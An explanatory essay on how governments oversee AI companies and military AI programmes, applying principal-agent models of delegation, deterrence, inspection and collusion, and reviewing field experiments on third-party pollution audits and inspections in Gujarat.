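# Government oversight of AI developers and military AI programmes whose units keep discretion

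## Who oversees whom, and what the overseen units still decide

Government oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that legislatures, regulators, inspectors and central government offices check on the people who build and use AI systems. In the United States it falls mainly on the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and on the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025. The department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Overseers write rules and read reports, but the teams that do the work choose the tests, propose the release date and often draft those reports. It is unclear whether this oversight changes what the teams do.

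The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, once before formal development and again before the military fields it. Some of these weapons are exempt, such as a supervised system that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship, so somebody must decide whether each new weapon needs approval. The directive leaves the military services and defence agencies to submit the weapons that do. A working group of central officials advises on whether a weapon needs approval, but only if a service or agency asks. The directive does not assign this decision to the programme office, the team that manages a weapon's design, testing and purchase. But that office knows the design and is likely to draft the account of how the weapon will be used, so in practice it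 probably decides many cases before any senior official hears of them.

Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review. The military may have been building no weapons subject to the review, or its offices may have kept finding their weapons exempt. An outsider cannot tell which from the lack of reviews alone.

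### Mandates, discretion and waivers

An oversight mandate is a law, order or agreement that gives one body, the overseer, the task of checking what another body does. An operational unit is the team whose work the overseer checks, such as a military programme office, a command, or a company's research or product team. Discretion is the range of choices a unit may make without prior approval. It can be wider in practice than on paper, because a body often has the recognised right to decide (formal authority) without actual control over the decision (real authority).

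A waiver is an official's permission to skip a requirement, granted under the rule that sets it. Waivers can create loopholes, but the two described here must be reported. Only the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review of autonomous weapons, in cases of urgent military need, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the department must now notify Congress of every such waiver. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies. An agency head can waive this requirement for at most a year and must report the waiver in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days.

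A unit needs no waiver if it concludes that a rule does not cover its system. Department guidance is supposed to require the unit to document that conclusion, but the notices to Congress that the Congressional Research Service lists include none for a finding that a weapon is exempt. A unit that wants to avoid review may therefore gain more from controlling the classification than from a generous waiver clause.

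### The military chain, from Congress to the operator

Congress decides how much money a programme gets, which commands exist in law and what the Pentagon has to report. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Congress withheld half of the continued funding for NGC2, a command-and-control project the Army developed internally, until the Pentagon supplied a report on the Army's detailed spending plans and showed that the project was secure. Such conditions give Congress real leverage, but it can come late. When a service develops technology outside the traditional channels, lawmakers may be able to restrict the budget only once the project is under way and needs more money.

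The Secretary of Defense sets the department's rules, divides authority among its offices and decides how strong its internal overseers are. NSPM-11, issued in June 2026, gave the Secretary 90 days to update the weapons directive, and the Secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days, with reasons. The Secretary has more discretion in dividing authority. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and a new unified combatant command requires a statute. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the officials planning the command wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". It is unclear how much of the command the Secretary could build that way.

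The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) decides what goes into department-wide AI guidance and what training to offer. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans of the largest weapon programmes and judges whether the testing was rigorous enough. Neither of these central offices runs the projects. According to GAO, the services and agencies carry out the CDAO's guidance and have to find the staff and money themselves.

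The CDAO's own position has been insecure. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that a charter due in June 2022 was still a draft two years later. Officials told the inspectors that the lack of policy had caused confusion about the office's responsibilities. The office's responsible AI toolkit was voluntary. In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO down a level, so that it reported to an under secretary instead of the Deputy Secretary.

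The services decide which systems to develop, arrange the legal review of each weapon and certify that operators have had the right training. They also have their own research budgets. Bloomberg Tax's *Pentagon's Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026) covers a GAO finding that the Pentagon's technology chief has little guarantee that this research matches the department's priorities. Combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations, decide where and when to use a system once they have it. They must also judge whether each use of an exempt weapon stays within its exemption, because any use outside it needs the senior approval.

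A programme office turns a requirement into a design, plans tests and a schedule, and describes the intended use on which the classification depends. The categories are not always clear. Before the 2023 revision of the directive, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urged the department to clarify which weapons required senior review. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) still saw no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

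MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance that took effect in September 2026. Under the guidance, developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also log which models and versions they used, which gives auditors a record to check. Developers presumably make the first decision about which functions are safety-critical.

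Operators decide when to activate a system, whether to trust its output and when to report that it misbehaved. Their share of the decisions may be shrinking. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revision of targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without public disclosure. Under the revision, the military would move away from systems in which a human initiates actions, towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Under that arrangement, an operator could still stop an attack but would not start it, and the time available to stop it would depend partly on choices designers made years earlier.

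### The company chain, from legislature to research team

The government oversees AI companies from outside. A Secretary of Defense can order a programme office to stop work, but a regulator has only the powers that a statute or an agreement gives it.

Legislatures decide whether AI developers owe any special duties, which developers owe them, and what the penalties are for a breach. In May, OpenAI (2026) published an account of how its safety practices fit emerging law, specifically California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act.

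Regulators decide what information to demand, when to investigate and how to respond, and some have a good deal of discretion in doing so. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* uses "supervision" to mean that a government gives its staff both powers to gather information and wide discretion over how to use it. The article defends supervision for frontier AI, arguing that no other form of regulation can preserve the benefits while avoiding the risks, but concedes that supervisors sometimes work with little accountability. Attorneys general can also act as overseers. Those of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires the directors to consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions.

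A company's board decides how closely to question the executives and which decisions need its consent. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing directors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the Trust must both approve when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, as Anthropic (2026) announced.

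Internal safety teams decide what evidence is good enough and what to recommend. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the reports on a new model, judges the remaining risk, recommends safeguards and advises on whether the model is safe enough to release. The group cannot halt a release, because OpenAI's leadership may reject its advice and decides the release date. A board committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

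Research and product teams decide what to train, which dangerous capabilities to test for, how hard to push the model during a test, and whether an odd result deserves a mention. Everyone above them has to work from those choices. Incident reporting also begins with these teams. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out stages for handling a critical safety incident, from detection and triage to external reporting. A regulator who relies on company reports will normally hear of an incident only after someone inside the company has noticed it and judged it serious.

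The company chose to set up much of this internal oversight. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which governs how the company assesses catastrophic risk, describes itself as a voluntary framework, and Anthropic issued five versions of it between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Revisions can tighten a policy, as the Trust's new powers show, but the company decides whether to tighten or loosen it.

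### Three tests of effectiveness

Effective oversight may mean that the overseer learns what happened, that the unit changes its conduct, or that harm decreases. A mandate can inform the overseer without changing the unit's conduct or reducing harm.

GAO's work on military AI has so far identified problems faster than the Pentagon has fixed them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage monitoring. The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, which concerned a coordinating council and a shortage of staff, but had implemented neither by 22 October. This is weak evidence of slow change, because GAO had published its report only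 eight days earlier.

Older commitments are better evidence of how the department responds to oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. GAO also asked Congress to consider directing the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which suggests that the department had not yet done so. Still, more than half of the 64 efforts were finished, so the department did respond, slowly and in part.

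Oversight may change how a unit behaves without reducing harm. For example, a programme office can appoint a responsible-AI lead and complete every form, yet field the same weapon on the same date as it would have otherwise. None of the figures above measures accidents or mistaken strikes. To show that oversight reduced them, an investigator would need to compare the unit with similar units that nobody oversaw, or with itself before the mandate began. This is difficult because serious accidents are rare and often secret. Incident reports are a poor substitute because they can rise either when harm increases or when units report it more openly. Oversight may also reduce harm without the overseer finding anything, because a unit that expects an inspection may take more care.

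### Why units keep discretion

A government could take these decisions away from the units, but it mostly does not, and some of the reasons are good. Units know their circumstances. The weapons directive requires only "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, and a 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service defends the vague word because the right level differs between weapons and settings. Speed also matters. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on counter-drone systems that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use and requires a signed explanation for any refusal. Secrecy limits how many people can check a military plan or a company's unreleased model. The units also usually have the experts, though governments have some control over that. Hegseth cut nearly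 100 civilian posts at the Pentagon's operational testing office in 2025, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that some of the remaining staff now cover programmes in areas of warfare they do not know well.

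## What formal models of delegation predict

Economists and political scientists have long studied how someone with the right to decide can control someone who knows more. They write down what each side wants and knows, work out what each would do, and compare the results under different rules. These models fit a Secretary of Defense overseeing a programme office better than a regulator with limited legal powers over an AI company. Their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions, but the models show which features of an overseer matter and yield testable predictions.

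### Control and initiative

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why a superior who has the right to overrule a subordinate often does not. In their model, an overseer and a unit can carry out one project from a list, and the projects all look identical at the start. Each project has one value to the overseer and a different value to the unit, which may care about prestige, careers or easier work. At least one project is so bad that neither side would pick blindly.

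Both sides then put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The overseer succeeds with probability E and the unit with probability e. An informed overseer picks its own favourite, whatever the unit recommends. An uninformed overseer accepts the unit's proposal, because the unit's favourite is worth something to the overseer and choosing at random would be worse. If neither side learns anything, no project goes ahead.

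Suppose the overseer has formal authority over every decision but becomes informed in 10% of cases, while the unit becomes informed in 80% (E = 0.1, e = 0.8). The overseer decides 10% of cases. In the other 90%, the unit has a proposal four times out of five, so it decides 72% of all cases, about seven times as many as the overseer. In the remaining 18%, nobody acts.

Now let the overseer's favourite project be worth 100 to the overseer, and the unit's favourite 60. Before the cost of its own effort, the overseer can expect

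E × 100 + (1 − E) × e × 60 = 10 + 43.2 = 53.2.

If the overseer hires more experts and raises E to 0.5, the figure rises to 74, provided the unit works as hard as before. But the unit will probably do less research, because it benefits from research only when the overseer is uninformed. If e falls to 0.5 as a result, the overseer expects 65. A fall of that size is plausible, because e would drop to about 0.44 under the common simplifying assumption that the unit's cost of effort rises with the square of the effort.

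How much this matters depends on how closely the unit's goals match the overseer's. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a unit whose favourite is worth 90 to the overseer.

| E and e | Overseer decides | Unit decides | Nobody acts | Expected payoff, unit's choice worth 60 | Expected payoff, unit's choice worth 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 10% | 72% | 18% | 53.2 | 74.8 |
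| 0.5 and 0.8 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 74 | 86 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 65 | 72.5 |

When the unit's goals are far from the overseer's, the extra checking is worthwhile if its burden on the overseer is less than 11.8, the difference between 65 and 53.2. When their goals are close, the extra checking leaves the overseer slightly worse off even if it imposes no burden. With these numbers, the break-even point is where the unit's choice is worth about 85 to the overseer.

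Initiative here means looking for good options that nobody has yet identified. A team that invents new ways to test a model for dangerous abilities shows initiative, and so does a programme office that finds a safer design. The trade-off matters little for a team filling in a required form, because that task involves no such search.

### How overseers lose real authority

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to the unit while the overseer keeps the formal right to decide. One is overload. An overseer responsible for many units has less time to learn about each, so E falls and the overseer approves more proposals it would have rejected had it understood them. In their model, the best-run organisation is always somewhat overloaded. A superior with time to interfere would break a promise not to, but one with too many subordinates cannot interfere much, and the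 subordinates know it. This gives some support to government cuts in oversight staff, such as those at the Pentagon's testing office, but only where the units make good choices on their own.

Urgency has a similar effect. The overseer must decide how long to check before it gives up and approves, and each week of checking delays any benefit from the project. The shorter the product's useful life, the less thorough the check. Aghion and Tirole also suggest, without modelling it formally, that a unit may submit late if it expects the overseer to dislike its project, because that leaves less time for checking. An overseer who understands this could check late submissions more closely. AI companies could use this tactic because they set their own release dates.

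Adding overseers does not always help. If several share the benefit of checking, each has a reason to leave the work to the others, and total checking may fall. If their goals differ, one is more likely to veto the project, but the unit may be able to play them off against each other. A military AI programme can answer to its own service, the testing director, the CDAO and several committees of Congress, so either situation could arise.

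An overseer with the power to overrule may also hear less from its units. Suppose a unit knows something that would make the overseer's checking easier. In the model, the unit shares it only if the overseer's favourite project would bring the unit more than a fraction e of what the unit's own favourite would, where e is the unit's chance of being informed. With e = 0.8, the threshold is 80%, so the best-informed units have the most reason to keep quiet. A unit that the overseer cannot overrule has nothing to lose by sharing and, if goals are far apart, will share more. This is an argument for letting units report incidents to someone who cannot punish them, though it leaves open who should then act on the reports.

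### When delegation pays

An overseer can also delegate the decision to the unit. The unit then chooses whenever it is informed, and the overseer's knowledge counts only when the unit has none. With the original numbers, the overseer would expect 50, compared with 53.2 if it kept the final decision. But a unit that nobody can overrule has more reason to do its research. If this raises e from 0.8 to 0.9, the overseer expects 55, so it does better by delegating even though the unit gets its way in every dispute.

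Aghion and Tirole conclude that delegation makes most sense when the decision matters more to the unit than to the overseer, when the overseer can trust the unit, and when the work is too new for the overseer to have experience with it. An overseer that already knows the answer most of the time should keep the decision. In the example, the threshold is 60% of the time, because the unit's choice is worth 60% as much to the overseer as the overseer's own choice.

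This is a serious argument for leaving discretion to AI developers and programme offices. They have most of the expertise, their work is new, and on many questions they want what the government wants, which is a system that works.

The argument weakens where a decision affects people outside the unit. Aghion and Tirole observe that companies usually let divisions run their own manufacturing and purchasing, but keep long-term investments and decisions that affect the rest of the firm at headquarters. By the same reasoning, a government could leave training methods and test tools to developers but still want a say in the release of a model that could harm outsiders.

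Aghion and Tirole also describe a middle course, contingent delegation, in which the unit starts work without prior approval and the overseer may stop it later at some cost. The overseer then holds stop authority, the power to halt a release, a deployment or a programme until a condition is met. An overseer will use this power only when the expected harm exceeds the cost of stopping. If halting a programme costs $50 million, a rational overseer will do it to prevent a $60 million loss but not a $40 million one. The cost of stopping usually grows as contractors hire staff and users come to depend on the system, so over time the overseer has reason to use the same legal power in fewer cases.

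### Detection and penalties

In the model so far, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with monitoring models, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling company money. In those models, more checking always improves behaviour. Much AI oversight resembles tax collection because the violation is defined in advance, such as failing to report a serious incident by the deadline.

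For such rules, economists use a simple deterrence condition. A unit that cares only about expected gains and losses will comply if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from the breach.

Suppose a developer would gain $40 million by skipping a required test, and the regulator would catch it one time in four. To deter this, the penalty must exceed $160 million, because a quarter of $160 million equals the $40 million gain. If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must exceed $800 million. If the law caps the penalty at $100 million, the chance of detection must exceed 40%. Legislatures do cap penalties, as the rules for AI developers will show, so often a regulator can strengthen deterrence only by improving detection.

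The condition is hard to apply. The gain may be a few months' lead over a competitor, which is difficult to price. The company pays a fine, but the manager who skipped the test may already have received the bonus. Fining a military programme office would mostly move public money from one part of government to another, so the penalty has to be something else, such as a smaller budget or a stalled career.

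### Patrols, alarms and inspectors

An overseer can look for breaches itself or rely on other people to complain. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz drew this distinction in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activities "at its own initiative", according to the definition quoted in the Wilson Center's *Governing in the Absence of Angels*. It can do this by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. In alarm oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and complain.

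Patrols take a lot of time and effort, and most of what they examine is fine. Alarms take little of Congress's effort because others do the watching. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore argued that a legislature that holds few inspections has not necessarily given up on oversight, and that an agency may behave well because it expects complaints. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes a disagreement about delegation between scholars who assume that expert bureaucrats will systematically mislead legislators, so that to delegate is to abdicate, and scholars who trust in the extensive oversight that legislatures carry out.

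Oversight that relies on alarms depends on the people who raise them. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call these people sentinels and review two models of how they fail. In one, by Prendergast, an agency's clients complain when it wrongly denies them a benefit but keep quiet when it wrongly grants one. The same bias is likely in AI, where a contractor will protest if a review delays its system but has no reason to report that a review was too lenient.

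In the other model, by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, judges dissent to alert a higher court. A judge whose views are too extreme dissents so often that the higher court stops paying attention. Campaigners who describe every new AI model as a catastrophe may be ignored for the same reason. Cameron and Gordon themselves analyse elections, where challengers have good reason to expose an incumbent's failures. In their analysis, such alarms can be very informative, but only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss them as fake.

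These weaknesses raise the penalty needed to deter a breach. Suppose an outsider notices half of all breaches, complains about half of those, and convinces the regulator half the time. The probability of detection is then 12.5%, and the penalty for the $40 million breach must exceed $320 million to deter it.

Patrols have a different weakness, because the inspector may side with the inspected. The economist Jean Tirole modelled this in 1986 with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the agent and can report or hide it. If a report would cost the agent $10 million, the agent will pay up to that much for silence. To get an honest report, the principal must offer a reward worth more to the supervisor than the agent's payment.

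The company can offer the inspector a favour instead of money, such as a future job, continued access to the laboratory or a pleasant working relationship. Such favours are usually worth less to the inspector than they cost the company. If a job offer costs the company $10 million but is worth only $3 million to the inspector, the government can outbid it with a reward of slightly more than $3 million for reporting a finding. A government can therefore fight collusion by paying inspectors for findings or by making favours harder to deliver, for example by rotating inspectors or restricting which jobs they may take afterwards.

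An inspector can also agree not to look at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. It finds that the principal can ignore such agreements under some conditions, which depend on the cost of supervision and how likely it is to produce information. When inspection is slow and rarely finds anything, as may be the case with a large AI model, it is difficult to tell whether an inspector who found nothing was lazy or unlucky.

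### Loss of control across layers

Instructions can also fail because they pass through many people. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, treated this loss of control as a limit on how large a firm can profitably grow. If each of five layers passes on 90% of what the top intended, about 59% arrives (0.9⁵). This can happen without anyone disobeying, if people at each layer interpret the instruction a little in their own favour or leave out what seems unimportant.

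Reports travelling upwards presumably lose content in the same way. If a problem passes up through five layers and the response comes back down through the same five, with each layer passing on 90%, only about 35% of the original content remains. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured a constant 90%, and the losses are unlikely to be equal. An order to log every model version probably loses less than an order to use "appropriate" judgment, because each layer can check whether the log exists.

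Calvo and a co-author found that loss of control limits the size of a firm if employees know when someone is monitoring them. If employees cannot tell, the height of the hierarchy does not limit the firm's size. This favours unannounced inspections over audits that a unit has weeks to prepare for.

### Civilian control of the military

The political scientist Peter Feaver applied these ideas to the armed forces in his 2003 book *Armed Servants*. *Agency Theory*, an article on civil-military relations in Africa, sets out his argument in detail. In his model, civilians are the principals and the military is the agent. The military "works" when it does what civilians want and "shirks" when it pursues something else, however energetically. In everyday politics, shirking looks more like the foot-dragging and leaks described in the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* than like mutiny.

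The military also advises the people who oversee it. *Agency Theory* compares this to taking advice from a car mechanic, who knows what is wrong with the car and profits from the expensive repair. An officer who dislikes a mission can overstate how many troops it needs. A programme office could similarly overstate the time and money that extra testing would take, and its overseers would struggle to prove it wrong.

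Feaver ranks civilians' tools for controlling the military by how intrusive they are. The least intrusive are limiting what they delegate, for example by writing the rules of engagement, and choosing officers whose views are close to their own. Civilians can also reward good conduct with lighter monitoring, since the military values autonomy. Warnings from journalists, think tanks and rival services are more intrusive, followed by audits and mandatory reports. The most intrusive tool is taking back the delegated authority.

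His main addition to the economists' models is that punishment is not automatic. The military's decision to obey depends on whether it expects civilians both to catch disobedience and to punish it. In the deterrence example, if the regulator punishes only half the breaches it detects, the required penalty doubles from $160 million to $320 million. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares two cases that show how much punishment can vary. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur for insubordination during the Korean War. General Colin Powell helped defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, and kept his post.

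Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argue that as new technology lets civilians watch operations more closely, commanders who see their autonomy shrinking will bargain more over the resources the president commits. Logging everything an AI system does could similarly shift disputes from what happened to what the unit needs in order to comply.

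Feaver also makes a moral argument. "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong," he writes, so an officer who evades a foolish order still shirks. Aghion and Tirole, by contrast, treat delegation as good whenever it produces better results for the principal. By Feaver's reasoning, a legislature might reasonably keep a decision about autonomous weapons even if the military would make it more competently.

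Older theories relied more on professional values than on monitoring. Samuel Huntington, whose 1957 theory Feaver set out to replace, expected officers to accept civilian control in return for autonomy in their own field. Feaver treats honour as one influence on what the military wants, and *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of each service to his approach. If culture matters as much as this suggests, two units under the same rules may behave quite differently.

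### Secret and fast-moving work

Several assumptions behind these models fail for classified programmes and for AI that changes every few months. Alarm oversight needs outsiders who can see what is going on, and secrecy shuts most of them out. The people who can still see are insiders with security clearances, who may risk their careers by complaining. Congress would then have to patrol more, but it is poorly equipped to do so. Amy Zegart, writing ten years after the September 2001 attacks, traced Congress's weak oversight of the intelligence agencies to limited expertise and weak control over their budgets, and found that electoral incentives helped to perpetuate both. Opinio Juris' *Eyes on Spies* (2011), a review of her book, calls the findings discouraging for anyone who sees Congress as the natural place to hold intelligence agencies to account.

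The case for delegation also assumes that the unit's favourite project is never a disaster for the overseer. Suppose instead that one proposal in 20 gives the overseer a payoff of −2,000, while the others give 60 as before. The average payoff is then −43, and an uninformed overseer should reject every proposal. Aghion and Tirole note that if the unit can supply evidence the overseer can verify, the overseer can withhold approval until the evidence rules out the harmful project, without learning enough to choose a project itself. This is a strong argument for making developers demonstrate safety before release. It fails if the overseer cannot check the evidence, whether because the tests are immature or nobody on its staff has the clearance to see them.

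Rapid change makes deterrence harder because deterrence needs a fixed definition of a breach. Anthropic revised its safety policy repeatedly in 2026, so an investigator would first have to establish which version applied at the time. Rapid change also makes it harder for an overseer to earn a reputation for intervening only when it matters, because that takes repeated dealings with the same people. The basic model also treats inaction as harmless, but when a system is already in use, inaction leaves it running.

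### Testable predictions

The models predict what an investigator should find when comparing units or changing the rules. Field experiments on inspection and autonomy have tested some of these predictions, mostly outside AI.

1. Overseers with more staff and time per unit will change more decisions, even if their legal powers stay the same. Counting vetoes is a poor test of this, because units stop proposing what they expect the overseer to reject. It is better to compare the proposals themselves, or to look at whose interests the final decisions serve.
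2. Closer checking will improve compliance with rules that define the breach in advance. Where the task is to find new solutions, it will reduce the unit's effort, and units with goals close to the overseer's will perform better with more autonomy.
3. Units whose goals differ from the overseer's will volunteer less information to a body that can overrule them than to one that cannot.
4. A small penalty will change little if the expected cost of a breach stays below the gain. Conduct should improve once detection or punishment becomes likely enough to reverse that.
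5. Inspectors who depend on the inspected organisation for pay or future work will report fewer problems than independent inspectors who examine the same sites.
6. Random patrols of secret programmes will uncover serious problems about which nobody had complained. If they seldom do, alarms work better under secrecy than the theory implies.
7. Compliance will fall as the number of layers between the overseer and the unit grows, and it will fall less where inspections come without warning.
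8. Overseers will use stop authority mainly early in a programme, or when the expected harm is very large. Frequent late stops over minor faults would count against the model.

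## What field experiments on inspection and autonomy found

In a field experiment, researchers randomly divide similar factories, villages or officials into groups, change the rules for one group and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups is probably due to the rule change. The experiments relevant to these predictions dealt with pollution, road building, workplace injuries and office supplies, not AI.

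### Auditors hired by the polluter

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many plants with high pollution potential must send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor. The Gujarat High Court created this scheme in 1996, with safeguards that look strict on paper. Audit teams must have technical qualifications and renew their certificate every two years, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off an auditor who files inaccurate reports.

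*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the safeguards had failed. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors who charged so little could not have taken all the required samples, so they presumably made up some of the readings. The regulator did not trust the reports and hardly used them.

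The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, known as back-checks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-check readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

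An audit firm that fell from the top half to the bottom quarter therefore lost 17,500 rupees on every audit, or 175,000 if it audited ten plants. In Tirole's model of collusion, this loss raises the price a plant must pay for a false report.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The table gives the share of readings for soot and dust in boiler smoke that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

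| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded this limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. A made-up reading just under the limit was convenient because it showed compliance without looking implausibly low.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80% (see table).

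On balance, the false reports seem to have come more from the auditors' contracts than from their character. More honest auditors might have chosen to work under the new rules, but that would not easily explain the results from firms that worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants under the new rules. When the researchers compared the firms' readings with back-checks, they found a difference in the same direction, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

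The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution at these plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still lie, and if plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business.

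About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while air pollution showed no clear change. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit. The size of the overall effect is uncertain because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping those readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

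The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit. This fits the deterrence condition, since honest reports changed conduct mainly where a severe penalty was likely.

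The reform seems to have been worth its cost. The researchers put the costs at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but they call these estimates "far from definitive". They also warn that the effect could fade after two years, for example if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat's regulator later issued new audit guidelines based on the research, according to *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, published by the IGC, a research centre that helped to fund the study.

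### Why more inspections did little

The Gujarat regulator also sends its own inspectors. In the year before the study, they inspected plants an average of about 1.2 times, and around 40% of plants received fewer inspections than the rules required.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate at 480 randomly chosen plants and compared them with 480 others. The regulator still chose where to send its other inspections. The share of readings within the limits rose by about 3.7 percentage points, from 61%, but this difference is only weakly distinguishable from chance, and average pollution hardly changed.

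The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) provides evidence that officials did not ignore the reports from the extra inspections. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were due extra inspections, and they responded to similar findings in similar ways. They could also be severe. They ordered one plant to close in January 2009, and it installed new equipment. They ordered it to close again in May, and it changed its production process and got permission to operate again in late June.

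The more likely explanation is that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Random inspections found fewer extreme violators, and the regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties on other plants. A moderately dirty plant could therefore have little reason to spend $17,000, the average cost of new pollution equipment, even after an extra inspection.

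The researchers fitted a model of inspections and penalties to the experimental data to estimate the value of letting the regulator choose its targets. In their simulations, the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure is less certain than the experimental result because it depends on the model's assumptions about how plants weigh penalties against the cost of cleaning up.

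Inspectors apparently knew things about the plants that were not in their own records. At the end of the experiment, the researchers took pollution readings and kept them from the regulator. Among plants that had not received extra inspections, those at more than five times the limit got about 0.67 more inspections over the next year than compliant plants, compared with an average of 1.4 inspections. This gap remained after the researchers accounted for the regulator's recent readings and penalties. Inspectors may have seen smoke or heard complaints from neighbours.

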